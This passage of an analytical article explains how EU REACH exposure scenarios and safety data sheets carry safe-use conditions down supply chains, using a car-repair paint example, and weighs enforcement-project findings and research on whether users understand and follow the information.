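The simplest way for a formulator to pass on safe-use conditions is to attach the exposure scenarios for the individual ingredients. This suits a customer that is also a formulator and needs substance-level information for its own products. It is much less suitable for a repair shop, which might receive one scenario that requires 90% effective extraction, a second that requires a respirator, and a third that requires neither. The shop would then have to work out what to do when all three substances are in the same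 tin.

The paint maker could instead combine the scenarios into one description of how to use the paint safely and append it to the sheet. ECHA suggests this for mixtures with a wide range of uses that need different precautions, such as a coating that one customer sprays and another applies with a roller.

For end users with a small number of similar uses, ECHA recommends putting the precautions directly into the main sections of the safety data sheet. This makes them easier to find but can hide where they came from. An end user must follow a supplier's scenario whether its contents appear in section 8 or in an annex. ECHA therefore advises formulators to label these conditions clearly. However, a formulator that had to write its own chemical safety report must annex the relevant scenarios.

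### Finding the ingredient that determines the precautions

Whichever layout it chooses, a firm must also decide what the precautions should be. Cefic and VCI offer a method called lead component identification, based on the assumption that precautions sufficient for the riskiest ingredient will usually be sufficient for the others. Which ingredient is riskiest, and therefore the lead component, depends on how much of each the paint contains, how readily it evaporates, and how little of it can cause harm, so it isn't necessarily the most toxic one.

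The formulator first classifies the paint's hazards. If the ingredients might strengthen or weaken one another's effects, for instance because one helps another penetrate the skin, the method does not apply and an expert has to assess the paint individually. If test results exist for the whole mixture, the formulator considers using them. The formulator also checks for carcinogens and mutagens with no known safe level. If one is present above the legal cut-off, its precautions take priority because they are generally the strictest.

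Otherwise, the formulator calculates a score for each ingredient that contributes to the paint's hazards, one route of exposure at a time. For vapour, the score is

$$\text{Lead component indicator} = \frac{\text{concentration} \times \text{vapour pressure}}{\text{DNEL}}.$$

Vapour pressure measures how readily a liquid evaporates. For skin contact, the formulator leaves out vapour pressure and uses the DNEL for skin. The table applies the inhalation method to a hypothetical paint with the original solvent, a second solvent and a toxic additive. The last column shows the score without vapour pressure.

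| Ingredient | Share of paint | DNEL (mg/m³) | Vapour pressure (hPa) | Score for vapour | Score without vapour pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solvent | 20% | 100 | 30 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Second solvent | 8% | 50 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Additive | 2% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

If a decorator applies the paint with a roller, the first solvent is the lead component because the additive, though harmful at a hundredth of the concentration, hardly evaporates. A spray gun, however, fills the air with droplets that contain all the ingredients. Leaving vapour pressure out of the calculation for spraying makes the additive the lead component. Cefic and VCI advise comparing the calculations with and without vapour pressure when it is unclear whether vapour matters. A painter using a spray gun breathes both vapour and droplets, so it would be prudent for the paint maker to base its precautions on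 both lead components.

The two solvents also need attention together if they both cause drowsiness. The method adds their scores, giving 9.2 for vapour, and keeps the first solvent as the lead component because it has the higher score of the two. It then converts the second solvent into an equivalent amount of the first. The second solvent's DNEL is half as high, so each percentage point of it counts as two:

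$$20\% + 8\% \times \frac{100}{50} = 36\%.$$

The paint maker now looks for precautions that would be adequate if the paint were 36% first solvent. These may include better extraction than the solvent's own scenario requires. Suppose the manufacturer's original estimate of 600 milligrams per cubic metre was for paint containing 5 to 25% solvent. ECETOC TRA, the exposure model from the earlier calculation, multiplies exposure by 0.6 in that range and by 1 above it, so at 36% the estimate without controls is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. Extraction that removes 90% brings it down to 100, exactly the DNEL, so the ratio is 1.0 and no longer below 1. Extraction that removes 95% brings it down to 50 and the ratio to 0.5.

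One Cefic and VCI example is a solvent mixture of 40% methanol and 55% 2-propanol with a little ammonium acetate. Methanol is the lead component for breathing, where it scores 52.2 against 2-propanol's 4.73, and for skin contact, where it scores 2.0 against 0.06. The formulator therefore takes the ventilation and glove requirements from methanol's scenario, but adds safety goggles because 2-propanol irritates the eyes. The scores rank ingredients by their effects on the body as a whole, so irritation, burns and allergies need a separate check. The glove material also has to resist every ingredient that could harm the skin.

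The method makes a large task manageable, but the scores only rank ingredients, so a score of 6 does not mean that exposure is six times too high. Multiplying by vapour pressure only roughly represents how much of an ingredient a worker breathes, and Cefic and VCI mention that people are exploring alternatives. The method leaves out fire and explosion, so a paint maker has to deal with those separately.

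The method also depends on the data that suppliers provide. Two suppliers of the same substance should give the same hazard data and DNEL, but Cefic and VCI say that in practice they often don't. A paint maker could therefore get a different lead component by changing supplier. When ingredients have no DNEL, the method uses animal test results instead to check that the formulator has not overlooked something more toxic. If the ingredient that ranks highest in this check has no DNEL of any kind, the formulator needs an expert.

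Cefic's *Safe Use Information for Mixtures under REACH and the Lead Component Identification* (2016) reports that a group from several kinds of organisation successfully tested the method and its spreadsheet tool for comprehension and reproducibility. This is good evidence that formulators can apply the method consistently, but much weaker evidence that the resulting precautions keep exposure down in a workshop.

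### Sector templates

The paint maker can also start from how people normally use paint. Trade associations know the typical products and working conditions in their sectors, and can write standard precautions for them. The paint maker chooses the set that fits its product and checks it against the scenarios from its suppliers. This is the bottom-up approach, whereas lead component identification starts from the ingredients.

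The sectors have two related templates. A sector-specific worker exposure description (SWED) records the typical conditions of a task, such as its duration, ventilation and protective equipment, for registrants to use in their assessments. Safe use of mixtures information (SUMI) is a short document that gives the end user the corresponding precautions. ECHA describes SUMI as the format that downstream user associations have agreed to append to safety data sheets for mixtures. The repair shop would receive one sheet about spraying paint instead of a separate scenario for each solvent and additive.

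If registrants base their scenarios on a sector's SWED, the paint maker is more likely to find that the SUMI matches what its suppliers have assessed. Cefic and VCI add that a limited number of templates can cover many mixtures, in language the trade already uses. But a template describes a typical product. If the paint contains an unusually toxic additive, the standard precautions may not be enough, and the formulator will find out only by comparing them with the additive's scenario. When the supplier's scenarios do not support the template, ECHA says the formulator has to take one of the steps required of any user whose use is not covered.

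### Finished articles

REACH requires much less information about finished objects, which it calls articles. A tin of paint is a mixture, but a car door is an article because its shape matters more to its function than its chemical composition does. Under Article 33, the seller must provide information only if a substance on the Candidate List makes up more than 0.1% of the article's weight. The seller then has to give business customers any information it has that they need to use the article safely, including at least the name of the substance. Consumers have to ask for this information, and the seller has 45 days to answer.

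Whether a product exceeds the 0.1% threshold can depend on whether sellers measure the substance against the whole product or against each article in it. Suppose a car weighing 1,000 kilograms contains a 100-gram cable sheath, and 5% of the sheath is a plasticiser on the Candidate List. The 5 grams of plasticiser are only 0.0005% of the car, far below the threshold, but their 5% share of the sheath is fifty times the threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2015 that the threshold applies to each article within a complex product, so the duty still applies when the sheath is part of a car.

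The duty still covers only substances on the Candidate List, and it does not require a safety data sheet or an exposure scenario. The solvent will have evaporated by the time the customer collects the car, but pigments and additives remain in the dried paint. If another repairer sands the door ten years later and breathes in the dust, REACH will not have required anyone to tell them what the paint contained.

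## Do the documents arrive, and are they correct?

National inspectors enforce these duties and coordinate through the Enforcement Forum, a network of the authorities responsible for chemicals law in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. From time to time the Forum picks a few duties, draws up a questionnaire, and has inspectors across Europe fill it in at the companies they visit. It calls these numbered projects REACH-EN-FORCE, or REF.

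REF-5 is the most useful project here because it covered exposure scenarios from registrants to end users. According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), inspectors visited 898 companies in 29 countries during 2017 and checked up to five substances at each. They inspected 302 companies as registrants, 270 as suppliers further down the chain (mostly formulators and distributors) and 519 as users. Some companies had more than one role.

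The inspectors checked whether the information was there and whether the documents agreed with one another, but not whether the information was correct. They also left out the sheets that formulators write for mixtures. Each country chose which companies to inspect, so Poland reported 149 inspections and Britain reported one. ECHA warns that the results may not represent the European market.

About 18% of the companies had broken at least one of the duties. The share was highest among wholesalers and retailers, at 31%, and lowest among makers of metal, electrical and similar goods, at 8%.

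### From supplier to user

Only 7% of the 455 registrants and suppliers who answered had failed to pass the scenarios on. Translation was the weakest point, since 12% of the companies selling into other countries had not put their extended safety data sheets into the local language.

End users reported worse results, with 24% of 519 saying they had received no extended sheet for the hazardous substances they used. Losses at each sale may explain part of the gap. If every supplier passes scenarios on 93% of the time, and the solvent goes from its manufacturer through a distributor and a paint maker to the repair shop, the scenario arrives in 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 80% of cases. The 24% could be too high, because formulators are allowed to put the conditions in the main body of the sheet, where a user might not recognise them as a scenario. It could also be too low, because the questionnaire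 asked whether the user had received *any* extended sheet, so a firm that received one but lacked four others could have answered yes.

Of the REF-5 users without scenarios, 92% had not asked their supplier why. Since 93% of them had an ordinary safety data sheet, they may not have noticed that anything was missing. Formulators and distributors were much more alert, and 81% of them checked whether scenarios were attached. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 86% said they asked for missing ones. In ECHA's podcast on a later project, Marko Sušnik of SMEUnited, which represents small firms, argued that a chemical with a bad safety data sheet is a broken product and that the buyer should complain.

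Users who did receive scenarios often received too many. Of 456 suppliers, 77% sent the same annex to every customer. A third of the annexes contained more than ten scenarios, and a few contained more than fifty. Over a third of the annexes with several scenarios had no table of contents. A repair shop might have to search through thirty scenarios, from solvent manufacture to consumer cleaning products, to find the one about professional spraying. Yet 58% of suppliers said that they took steps to match scenarios to their customers' uses, so at least a third of suppliers must have said this while sending every customer the same annex.

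The last step is from the employer to the worker. In REF-5, 98% of the companies with extended sheets made them available to workers. That figure may be too high. ECHA's earlier *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) found that 93% of companies gave workers access formally, but only 79% did when inspectors examined access in practice.

### Faithful copies of faulty reports

While the REF-5 inspections were under way, ECHA's own staff checked 82 exposure scenarios at their source, in 50 chemical safety reports covering 42 substances. Some reports had no exposure assessment, or only part of one. Registrants had not updated others after the substance's official classification changed. Precautions were too vague to follow. Some companies had used exposure models for situations the models don't cover, or had made reductions they didn't justify.

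One listed fault is applying a linear reduction to ECETOC TRA, the exposure model used in the solvent calculation. This presumably means, for example, halving the exposure because a task takes four hours instead of eight, when the model's own factor for four hours is 0.6.

ECHA concluded that these reports were too poor to support confidence in their safety conclusions. But it had selected the reports to help the inspectors, and it lists the common faults without counting them, so the exercise cannot show what share of all reports is bad. According to Food Packaging Forum's summary of another ECHA report, companies passed their safety assessments down the chain in about 90% of cases, but the assessments were incomplete about half the time.

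Suppliers often copy scenarios from the chemical safety report, which is a sensible way to avoid new mistakes but also passes these faults on to customers. In 63% of the 190 cases that inspectors checked, the scenarios attached to the safety data sheet were an exact copy of those in the report.

The solvent example shows how this could hurt the painter. The correct limit was 100 milligrams per cubic metre, and a full day's spraying without controls exposed the painter to 600. Suppose the manufacturer's report mistakenly gives the limit as 200. Extraction that removes 80% of the solvent now looks sufficient:

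$$600 \times (1 - 0.8) = 120, \qquad \frac{120}{200} = 0.6.$$

The manufacturer copies the 80% into its scenario, the paint maker copies it into the sheet for the paint, and the repair shop buys a system that achieves it. The painter breathes 120 milligrams, and the true ratio is 1.2, even though the documents all agree and the shop followed its supplier's instructions.

An inspector following the REF-5 questionnaire would probably find nothing wrong. Inspectors compared the scenarios with the safety reports and found the information on protecting workers almost identical in 92% of cases. ECHA attributes much of this agreement to copying. A consistency check can catch mistakes a supplier makes in passing on a report, but not flaws already in the report.

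Under joint registration, companies that register the same substance share a submission, but ECHA's staff found several versions of the same safety report within one submission. Some companies had not updated their versions after the lead company dropped a use. Two manufacturers of the same solvent can therefore send a paint maker different scenarios for the same job, and the paint maker has no obvious way to tell which is out of date.

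Inspectors also commented, outside the formal questionnaire, on documents they had seen. Some scenarios came only in English or in poor translations, and some gave a different safe level from the one in the main body of the sheet. The standard phrases were often too general to be useful. Users could not verify an extraction system's effectiveness when the scenario gave it as a percentage, as ECHA's own specimen does. Inspectors also described sheets for mixtures as poor, but nobody measured their quality.

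### Reporting back to suppliers

Reports from customers could correct some of these errors. REF-5 found that companies usually reported the mistakes they spotted. Of 246 formulators and distributors, 18% had found inappropriate or unnecessary precautions in a scenario, and all but about one of them had told their supplier. Most suppliers replied, and 92% of the companies that answered the question received an updated sheet. Another 14% had extra information that belonged in the sheet, and nearly all of them had passed it on. However, companies gave these answers to an inspector, and not telling their supplier would have been a breach.

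They were much less likely to report a use that the supplier had not covered. ECHA reports that 43% of 258 formulators and distributors had identified such a use, and that 70% of the 110 who answered had not told their supplier. Asking a supplier to cover a use is optional, so most of these companies had not broken any rule.

The 70% is probably too high. Companies answered only one question on the subject, which was whether they had informed their supplier of a use that was not covered. They could choose "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the 43% appears to be everyone who did not choose "not applicable". A company with no uncovered uses could easily have answered "no", and it would then be counted as not having informed its supplier.

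Suppliers' own records also suggest that not much comes back. About 80% of registrants and suppliers had a system for handling information from customers, but in an optional question on how many enquiries they received each year, 231 of 317 had received none about uses. (The questionnaire had no box for zero, so some of these may be blanks.)

### Working outside the scenario

Of 381 users who had received scenarios, 98% told inspectors that the scenarios were relevant to their work. About three quarters said they had applied the conditions without changes, and the rest had used scaling. Yet 10% of 364 users, about 36 companies, were working outside the conditions. Only one had written its own chemical safety report for that reason. A few more had a use that the supplier had not identified, or had received no scenario for their use, and none of these had written a report.

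These users had not necessarily broken the law. Some would have qualified for an exemption, and others might have taken another route open to them. ECHA does not report how many fell into each category. Even so, the user's own assessment is supposed to be the safeguard when a supplier's scenario doesn't fit, and one report from about 36 companies suggests that users rarely carry one out.

### Has the quality of safety data sheets improved?

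The Forum has checked safety data sheets in several projects, and the headline figures look as though they could go on a graph:

| Project | Report | What inspectors checked | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF-1 | 2012 | Language and the 16 headings | 17% of 7,049 sheets faulty |
| REF-2 | 2013 | Content of sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 | 52% of 1,112 companies had faulty sheets |
| REF-6 | 2019 | Content of sections 2, 3, 9, 11, 12 and 16, for mixtures | 33% of 3,134 sheets faulty |
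| REF-11 | 2024 | New requirements from 2023, and content | 35% of 2,528 sheets faulty or not supplied |

The figures from these enforcement projects shouldn't be read as a trend. In REF-1, a sheet with the wrong classification and useless advice on gloves would pass if it was in the right language and had all its headings. ECHA's *Final report of the first coordinated REACH enforcement project* (2012) warns in a footnote against taking the 17% as an improvement on earlier, more detailed surveys. The REF-6 figures come from *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, a poster by the Society for Chemical Hazard Communication, and cover different sections of the sheet from those in REF-2. ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019) gives the same warning about representativeness as REF-5. ECHA did call the REF-2 sample representative, but about three quarters of the companies in it were chemical manufacturers,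 so it can't represent wholesalers or importers very well.

The REF-2 report is also inconsistent about units, describing the 52% in one place as a share of sheets and in another as a share of companies. It must be a share of companies, because the underlying count is 580 of 1,112 companies, and ECHA (2012) presented the preliminary result that way. ECHA (2019), a later report on improving the sheets, described the result as about half of 4,500 sheets.

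The difference matters because inspectors looked at about four sheets per company. If 17% of sheets were faulty and the faults fell at random, the share of companies with at least one faulty sheet would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^4 \approx 53\%.$$

Faults probably cluster in careless companies, so the true share of faulty sheets was likely higher than 17%. Section 8, on exposure controls, was faulty in 18% of sheets, and the rates for all five sections add up to 68%, so between 18% and 68% of sheets had a fault in at least one of those sections. REF-11's 35% falls within that range, so it could be an improvement or a deterioration.

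ECHA nevertheless sees progress. In its podcast, Maciej Baranski, who leads its team on harmonised enforcement, compared the earlier 52% with the present 35% and called the improvement visible. Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman, who chaired the REF-11 working group, also thought the trend was positive, but told listeners to treat it with caution because the projects had looked at different things and the law had changed. His caution seems right. Baranski also said inspectors keep finding the same basic faults as decades ago, such as wrong classifications and incomplete information on exposure controls.

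There is better evidence that more sheets now arrive. In REF-1, 26% of the sheets required for 7,106 products were missing, although the gaps were concentrated in 11% of the companies. In REF-11, suppliers failed to provide a sheet in only about 4% of cases. The samples still differ, but checking whether a sheet was provided left inspectors in both projects little room for judgement.

Some other REF-11 figures are more relevant to safe use than the 35%. Inspectors in 28 countries carried out REF-11 during 2023. Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the agency's announcement, reports that 27% of the sheets had deficient content, such as errors in hazard identification, composition or exposure controls, and that 18% lacked exposure scenarios. Some of the worst results concerned the new requirements. Two thirds of the sheets that needed information on nanoforms (very small particles of a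 substance) lacked it, as did nearly half of those that needed information on hormone disruption. The new rules had taken full effect only in January 2023, so part of the 35% may come from companies that were late to update their sheets.

Customers also don't always receive updated sheets. About 19% of suppliers had no routine for sending a revised sheet to customers they had supplied in the previous 12 months, and ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* (2025) reports 21% non-compliance with the duty to provide updated sheets. So when a manufacturer corrects the solvent's safe level, the paint maker and everyone after it may keep working from the old one.

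Other Forum projects have covered subjects other than ordinary safety data sheets. ECHA's *REF-10 project report* (2023) concerns the chemical compliance of products, so its results belong in a different series. ECHA's *Report of the REF-9 project* deals with authorisations, where public authorities set the conditions, unlike in a supplier's scenario. Even so, National Law Review (2023) notes that the project's recommendations were for the European Commission to make future decisions clearer and for suppliers to improve their sheets. The report's annex includes inspectors' comments on how enforceable the conditions were. In REF-11, 16% of the sheets checked still lacked information that an authorisation decision required.

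None of these projects has both thoroughly checked the sheet's accuracy and checked the workplace. REF-15 may come closer. According to Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety*, inspectors will visit workplaces in 2027 to check that sheets describe the risks accurately and that companies apply the recommended precautions. The Forum's report is due in 2028.

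### What inspectors do about breaches

Inspectors usually respond to a faulty safety data sheet with advice. In REF-5, they found 296 infringements and took 665 measures, often several for one breach. Verbal advice made up 36% of the measures, written advice 33%, administrative orders 16% and fines 4% (28 fines). There were no prosecutions, but about a third of the follow-up work was unfinished when the countries reported.

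Earlier projects were at least as lenient with fines. Inspectors in REF-1 found 530 companies in breach, which led to 18 fines and six criminal complaints. In REF-2, inspectors found 789 companies in breach of REACH or the related law on classification and labelling. They gave advice to 69% of them and orders to 21%, fined eight and filed criminal complaints against four. Inspectors in REF-11 again relied mainly on written advice, with some orders, fines and criminal complaints. Suleiman described the approach as guiding suppliers first and using harsher measures later.

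Advice makes sense for small companies that don't know the rules, and there are many of them. ECHA noted that companies' knowledge of REACH in the first project ranged from "quite good" to "never heard of it before". But advice gives a large company much less reason to spend money on its safety reports before an inspection, since the likely penalty for waiting is a written instruction to do that work.

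Inspectors advise the company they visit, which may not be the one that made the mistake. If the manufacturer's safety report has the wrong limit for the solvent, an inspector at the repair shop can tell the owner to question the sheet, but only the manufacturer, which may be in another country, can correct the assessment. In REF-5, inspectors forwarded 21 cases to authorities in other member states.

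## Do the people who handle chemicals understand and follow the information?

Nearly all the users who had received exposure scenarios told inspectors that the scenarios were relevant to their work. Researchers, who had no power to issue fines, heard many more complaints when they asked similar questions. *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments* (Otten, Marquart and colleagues, 2022) examined in detail how companies pass on, read and use safe-use information. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Cefic's research programme paid for the work, and the study's advisory team included people from Shell, Dow, ECHA, and Dutch and German public institutes. The findings reflect poorly on the industry's documents, although the conclusion that scenarios are too complicated is also convenient for the companies that have to write them.

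The researchers first found 44 existing documents and examined 21 closely, only about a third of which were scientific studies. They then studied six Dutch cases: a packaging machine company, a large maker of electrical equipment, a self-employed handyman, a group of paint and glue makers, a road and tunnel builder, and a company that sells cosmetics and cleaning products. They held 18 interviews with 24 people for these cases, and three more with two registrants and a building trade association. (The summary's figure of 21 stakeholders seems to be the number of interviews.) They also collected 37 safety documents, including the label on the handyman's cleaning agent. Finally, they held three online workshops with 25 people from ten European countries, plus members of the advisory team, to check whether the Dutch results matched experience elsewhere.

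### What users make of the documents

Many end users had never heard of exposure scenarios. One reason is that they mostly buy mixtures, which often come without separate scenarios.

People who did know about scenarios generally found them too long and too complex. A single scenario may fill only a page or two, but the full set for a widely used substance can run to hundreds of pages. A representative of paint and glue makers said the average user "simply wants to know what to do (mask on or not)". Workshop participants rated how strongly they recognised each finding in their own country, and the complaint about complexity scored 4.3 out of 5.

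Complex hazard information can also make people too cautious. Some users overestimated a substance's dangers because they couldn't interpret the information. An employee at the packaging machine company said that customers who don't understand the sheet search online and draw the wrong conclusions. The company now runs a workshop when it sells its products.

Part of the problem is that nobody is sure who should read a scenario. Workshop participants agreed that it isn't meant for workers, and that someone has to turn it into workplace instructions first. A large company has a safety specialist to do this, but in a repair shop with four employees, the owner has to do it in addition to repairing cars.

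### A handyman, a factory and a building site

The handyman bought his materials from a builders' wholesaler, which didn't always include safety documents. When it did, he mostly didn't read them. He hadn't known that polyurethane foam and construction glue could harm him, so better information might have helped with those. But he also noticed ethanol vapour, which made him feel slightly high, and he responded by leaving the door ajar. The foam came with gloves, which he usually left off because they made it hard to pick up screws. Colleagues made fun of people who wore safety glasses.

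Otten and colleagues explain this with a psychological model. Knowing about a hazard is the first step, but what people do also depends on what they expect to gain or lose, how their colleagues behave, and whether the precaution gets in the way. Gloves, for example, are an immediate nuisance, while the harm they protect against may come years later or not at all. A clearer data sheet would change only some of these factors.

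The electrical company, with over 1,000 employees, had a much more elaborate system. A safety coordinator received the sheet and asked management for permission to use the substance. A central department then wrote a company version and a short instruction card, which went back through the coordinator and a local contact to the operators. Even so, an experienced operator said he trained new staff by showing them what to do, and that documents played little part. New staff can still learn the sheet's instructions this way, without reading it, if the demonstration follows the card. The weak point was habit, as staff used ethanol about 15 times a day and sometimes forgot their glasses, which they didn't need for other tasks.

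The road builder had paid for a phone app with data sheets and instruction cards, but most people on its sites worked for subcontractors and had no access to it. Some operators thought the app was incomplete, so they searched for sheets online, printed them and kept them in a binder. The cards were in Dutch, though some crews came from abroad.

Otten and colleagues conclude from these cases and the earlier literature that awareness of REACH is lower further down the supply chain and in smaller, less technically advanced firms. The cases alone are weak evidence for this, since one handyman represents all very small businesses. The researchers also found the companies through their own contacts and trade associations, and two firms declined to take part.

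A larger and more recent study supports the same conclusion. In *Occupational exposure limits and REACH requirements in workplace risk management*, Taxell, Koponen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 323 company safety managers in Finland, Latvia, Norway and Slovenia, 94 of them in vehicle maintenance and repair. They also surveyed 85 labour inspectors and interviewed 49 inspectors and other specialists. Interviewees in all four countries said awareness varied widely and larger companies generally knew more. Of the companies surveyed, 31% had not yet considered whether they complied with legal exposure limits, and 21% had not considered whether they complied with REACH restrictions.

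The true figures may be worse, because outside Latvia only 10 to 16% of the managers replied, and those who did probably care more than most. The survey asked about exposure limits, authorisations and restrictions, so it didn't directly test exposure scenarios. But managers named safety data sheets and suppliers as their most important sources of news about these rules. Small firms without a specialist therefore depend heavily on documents they are poorly equipped to read.

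### Updates, feedback and blame

Inspectors had found that about a fifth of suppliers had no routine for sending out revised sheets. According to the Dutch interviews, suppliers with long-running contracts often send the sheet only with the first delivery. Even when an update reaches the company, it may not reach the workers who use the chemical. It may go to a commercial department that doesn't forward it. At the electrical company, the central safety department could notify coordinators of new versions, but coordinators could switch the notifications off.

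Suppliers also get very little feedback from users. When interviewers asked senders whether they had checked that anyone understood their documents, most said no. This was as true between departments of one company as between a supplier and its customer. One registrant explained that, to give feedback, a user would have to spend time measuring and reporting on processes that might be confidential, and would get nothing in return.

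Otten and colleagues write that REACH doesn't oblige anyone to give feedback. That is true of new uses, but Article 34 requires users to report new hazards and doubts about precautions. If specialists can overlook that duty, a repair shop is unlikely to know about it.

The interviewees also blamed one another. Formulators and end users said their suppliers sent poor or incomplete information. Registrants agreed that some suppliers were "cowboys" but denied being among them, and said the real problem was that users couldn't interpret what they received. Both complaints are plausible, since ECHA found faulty safety reports and users described being confused, but a company that blames others has less reason to improve its own work.

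### How well workers understand warnings

The difficulty predates REACH. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviews 24 studies, selected from 280 articles, that included laboratory analyses, site audits and surveys. Most of the studies that checked accuracy found sheets that left out some of the chemicals present, including known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies. Studies of comprehension consistently linked poor presentation and complex language to poor understanding among workers. The review came out before suppliers commonly attached REACH exposure scenarios to the sheets, so it doesn't show whether the scenarios helped.

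According to Otten and colleagues, a later Dutch study by Marquart and Dieperink-Hertsenberg (2016) reported that none of the sheets it examined was good enough or usable enough for end users. But when a sheet had scenarios attached, they added something useful in about two thirds of cases, because they described the precautions more specifically. These were experts' judgements, and an expert may find useful information deep in a long document that a worker such as a painter never reaches.

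Many workers don't understand even simple warning symbols. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which only three of 12 symbols were correctly identified by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81%) and the symbols for flammable (61%) and explosive (54%). In another South African study, of 115 farm workers exposed to pesticides, 52% didn't know that the label carried pictograms. Of ten pictograms, only the one for wearing gloves got more than 50% correct answers. Many of the workers in the first study had no safety training, so the results may not carry over to a European factory, but symbols are also far easier to understand than written conditions on something like extraction efficiency.

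In a Finnish survey covered by Otten and colleagues, many respondents said they could easily find what they needed in a safety data sheet. They mostly looked up the hazards and the protective equipment. Both were in the main body of the sheet long before REACH, so the parts they used most predate it.

### Would following the scenario keep exposure down?

Even a worker who follows a scenario exactly depends on the exposure estimate behind it. *The Use of Exposure Models in Assessing Occupational Exposure to Chemicals* (Landberg, 2018) compared air measurements from 29 work situations, at 11 Swedish companies in seven industries, with estimates from three models that registrants use.

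REACH calls for a cautious estimate, so Landberg used each model's 90th percentile, the level that exposure should exceed only about 10% of the time. On that basis, the measured exposure should have been higher than the estimate in about three of the 29 situations. The results were:

| Model | Share of situations where measured exposure was higher | Number of situations |
|---|---|---|
| ECETOC TRA | 31% | 9 |
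| Stoffenmanager | 17% | 5 |
| Advanced REACH Tool | 3% | 1 |

ECETOC TRA, the model used in the earlier solvent calculations, performed worst. When Landberg compared the results with limit values, ECETOC TRA also most often rated situations as safe that the measurements showed were not. The sample is small, but nine cases where one would expect three is hard to attribute to chance. The measured figure for each situation was also an average (a geometric mean), so some individual readings would have been higher.

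Landberg also had 13 people visit four workplaces together and assess the same situations with Stoffenmanager. In the worst case, the highest estimate was about 160 times the lowest. The users had watched the same work and used the same model, so the difference came from their inputs. Suppose one assessor estimates the solvent in the repair shop at 5 milligrams per cubic metre and another at 800. With a DNEL of 100, the first gets a risk characterisation ratio of 0.05 and the second 8.

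In a separate case study, Landberg compared 222 registered exposure scenarios with the work they were supposed to describe. The researchers visited the workplaces and modelled exposure again under the actual conditions. The new ratios were generally much lower than the registered ones. This is reassuring, and expected if registrants write scenarios to cover many kinds of workplace. But when the researchers used the Stoffenmanager model, about 12% of the new ratios were above 1. These tended to involve substances with low DNELs and high vapour pressures, which some solvents have.

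These ratios came from models, not air measurements, and given the 160-fold disagreement it would be unwise to rely on any single one. But they do show that a registered ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee that a particular workshop is safe. Landberg thinks it would be safer for companies to estimate their own exposure, with measurements where necessary. That is good advice for companies that can afford it, but in the survey by Taxell and colleagues, only 55% of companies measured exposure, and small ones did so less often than large ones.

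### The overlap with workplace safety law

Employers had a duty to protect workers from chemicals before REACH, and still do. Under a 1998 EU directive on chemical agents, an employer has to assess the risks in its own workplace and control them in a set order of preference. It should first try to replace the hazardous substance, then use technical measures such as extraction, then reorganise the work, and rely on masks and gloves last. National law also sets occupational exposure limits, which cap the concentration of particular substances in workplace air.

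An exposure scenario covers one substance in a typical workshop, but the employer has to assess everything in the actual workshop. The repair shop has to consider the paint, thinner and sanding dust together, with its own fans and working hours. Taxell and colleagues found that specialists in Finland, Latvia and Norway used occupational exposure limits as their main reference for measurements. The specialists didn't use the DNELs from REACH in the same way, although some said they used whichever figure was stricter. Many people don't separate the two systems, and the Dutch interviewees tended to see all chemical safety rules as one set.

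Following one system does not always satisfy the other. In ECHA's example scenario for professional spraying, the respirator was mandatory but the supplier specified no extraction. A shop could follow that scenario exactly and still fall short of the directive, which requires employers to consider technical measures before respirators.

Urbanus, Tjoe Nij and Tietz (2024), in *The role of European chemical manufacturing companies in promoting effective communication*, go further and argue that exposure scenarios seem redundant for protecting workers' health. They say employers already have to make their own risk assessments, and the main body of the safety data sheet gives them enough information to do so. They add that scenarios are generic, that the simpler exposure models are imprecise for specific workplaces, and that frequent changes make it very hard to keep information on mixtures up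 to date. The three work for Shell, Dow and the European solvents industry group, so their employers or members would save much work if exposure scenarios were no longer required. Urbanus and Tjoe Nij also sat on the advisory team for the TNO study.

The argument is fairly convincing for large companies. Some already apply stricter standards than those in the scenarios, according to a presentation by Tjoe Nij that Otten and colleagues cite. The argument is weaker for small companies, because it assumes the employer has done an assessment. Labour inspectors told Taxell and colleagues that even a basic risk assessment was often missing. Urbanus and colleagues themselves say that workers outside industrial sites may benefit most from use-specific advice.

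Otten and colleagues point out that a firm that hasn't assessed its risks probably isn't studying exposure scenarios either. The scenario does little for employers, whether or not they have experts. This is a serious objection to the scenario as a document for end users, but not to making manufacturers assess hazards, because employers still need a safe exposure level to work from. Where a substance has no occupational exposure limit, the DNEL may be the only such level available.

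### Has the information reduced exposure or disease?

Otten and colleagues looked for sound studies of whether REACH's communication tools had made work safer, and found none. Nobody had compared workplaces before and after they received the information, or similar workplaces with and without it. The information may still have an effect, but the evidence on this consists mostly of surveys, expert opinion and the views of companies and authorities.

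In a study of Swedish downstream users, Schenk and Antonsson (2015) found that most of the people they spoke to thought exposure scenarios could be a useful source of safety advice, but that REACH had not yet had a major impact on how these companies managed chemical risks at work. Labour inspectors suggested that information useful to a large company with experts might be of little use to a small one. The European Commission was more positive in its second review of REACH, published in 2018, and observed that REACH was improving precautions at work and communication along the supply chain. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since the Swedish study covered the early years, when many scenarios were new. But Otten and colleagues, who report both results, still concluded in 2022 that scenarios had not had a major impact on workplace risk management.

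The best sign that information changes practice comes from an Italian survey. Companies that revised their workplace risk assessment after receiving a new or updated safety data sheet most often did so because a substance's hazard classification had changed. Unlike most exposure scenarios, a new warning that a solvent may cause cancer is short, alarming and easy to find. Revising an assessment doesn't itself reduce exposure, but it is a step towards doing so.

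Disease would be the most convincing measure, but it is also the hardest to use. According to Otten and colleagues, countries record occupational diseases poorly or not at all, many take years to develop, and each is rare enough that a change would be hard to detect. REACH also applied across the whole EU, so there was no comparable group of workers without it.

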